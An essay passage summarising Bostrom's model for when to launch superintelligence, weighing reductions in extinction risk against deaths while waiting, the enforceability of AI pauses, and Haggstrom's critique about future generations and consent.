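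But governments would have to enforce the pause for all that time. If they made chips ten times as expensive while the underlying price of computing kept halving every two and a half years, the price would be back where it started in a little over eight years. Stopping progress in algorithms would mean controlling what researchers publish. And any country that abandoned the pause might become enormously rich, a stronger temptation than the one that has kept tax havens in business despite repeated efforts to close them. A pause of many decades might therefore require something close to a world government with intrusive powers of surveillance.

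This is a serious reason not to want such a pause, and also a reason to doubt that one would happen, since most governments and voters would probably give up the pause before accepting that much surveillance. A long pause seems more likely to break down than to become permanent, unless AI hardware remains easy to monitor.

Some past moratoriums have lasted until rules replaced them, but others have collapsed first. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a conference the following February replaced the halt with safety guidelines. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, but two years later the three countries signed a treaty that permanently banned tests everywhere except underground.

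Bostrom thinks the risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. If the leading developer pauses by using up its own lead, the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, especially if it comes from a political movement that stigmatizes superintelligence. An international prohibition carries the greatest risk because, if tightly enforced, it would leave nowhere for development to continue. Pauses can also go wrong without lasting too long. For example, an exemption for national security could push AI work into military programs that the public can't scrutinize.

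### What each year of waiting costs

Bostrom models the best time to launch superintelligence by weighing safety progress against the deaths that occur in the meantime. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by curing aging and disease. In his model, launching now is therefore better than never launching if the risk of extinction is below 97 percent.

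If waiting makes AI safer, the best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate today (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the danger. To illustrate, suppose that safety work cuts the danger by 10 percent a year. The model then recommends launching once the risk is down to 18.6 percent. That takes about nine years if the risk starts at 50 percent and about eight months if it starts at 20 percent.

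A 10 percent budget would forbid both launches and require about six more years of waiting. The model's best launch date fits within such a budget only if safety work cuts the danger by roughly 20 percent a year or more. So someone who accepted Bostrom's assumptions might face growing pressure to abandon the budget, even if no rival cheated and no government changed.

In most of the more detailed versions of Bostrom's model, the best course is to move quickly until AI is ready to launch and then pause for months or a few years. Researchers could learn fastest at that stage because they could study the actual system instead of weaker predecessors. If medicine greatly reduced deaths from aging, fewer people would die while waiting, and the best delay could be much longer.

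Another version adds safety tests. The initial risk is unknown and could be anywhere from 1 to 99 percent, and researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a given test 20 percent of the time. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which a fixed delay doesn't allow. That favors ending a budget on evidence, but an assessor with a 10 percent budget would need to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and the test results are usually not enough to do that.

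These results count only people alive now, and Bostrom explicitly leaves future generations for later work. The omission matters a great deal because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. In 2003, Bostrom showed that if those generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this restriction reckless in a paper that policymakers might read as advice. Bostrom counts people's concern for their relatives and friends, but only those already alive, so a wish for humanity to continue doesn't count in the calculation. Haggstrom also doubts that many people would accept even a small chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to a thousand, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. Even if a life-expectancy model estimates the best date accurately, it can't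 establish that people agree to the risk. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.
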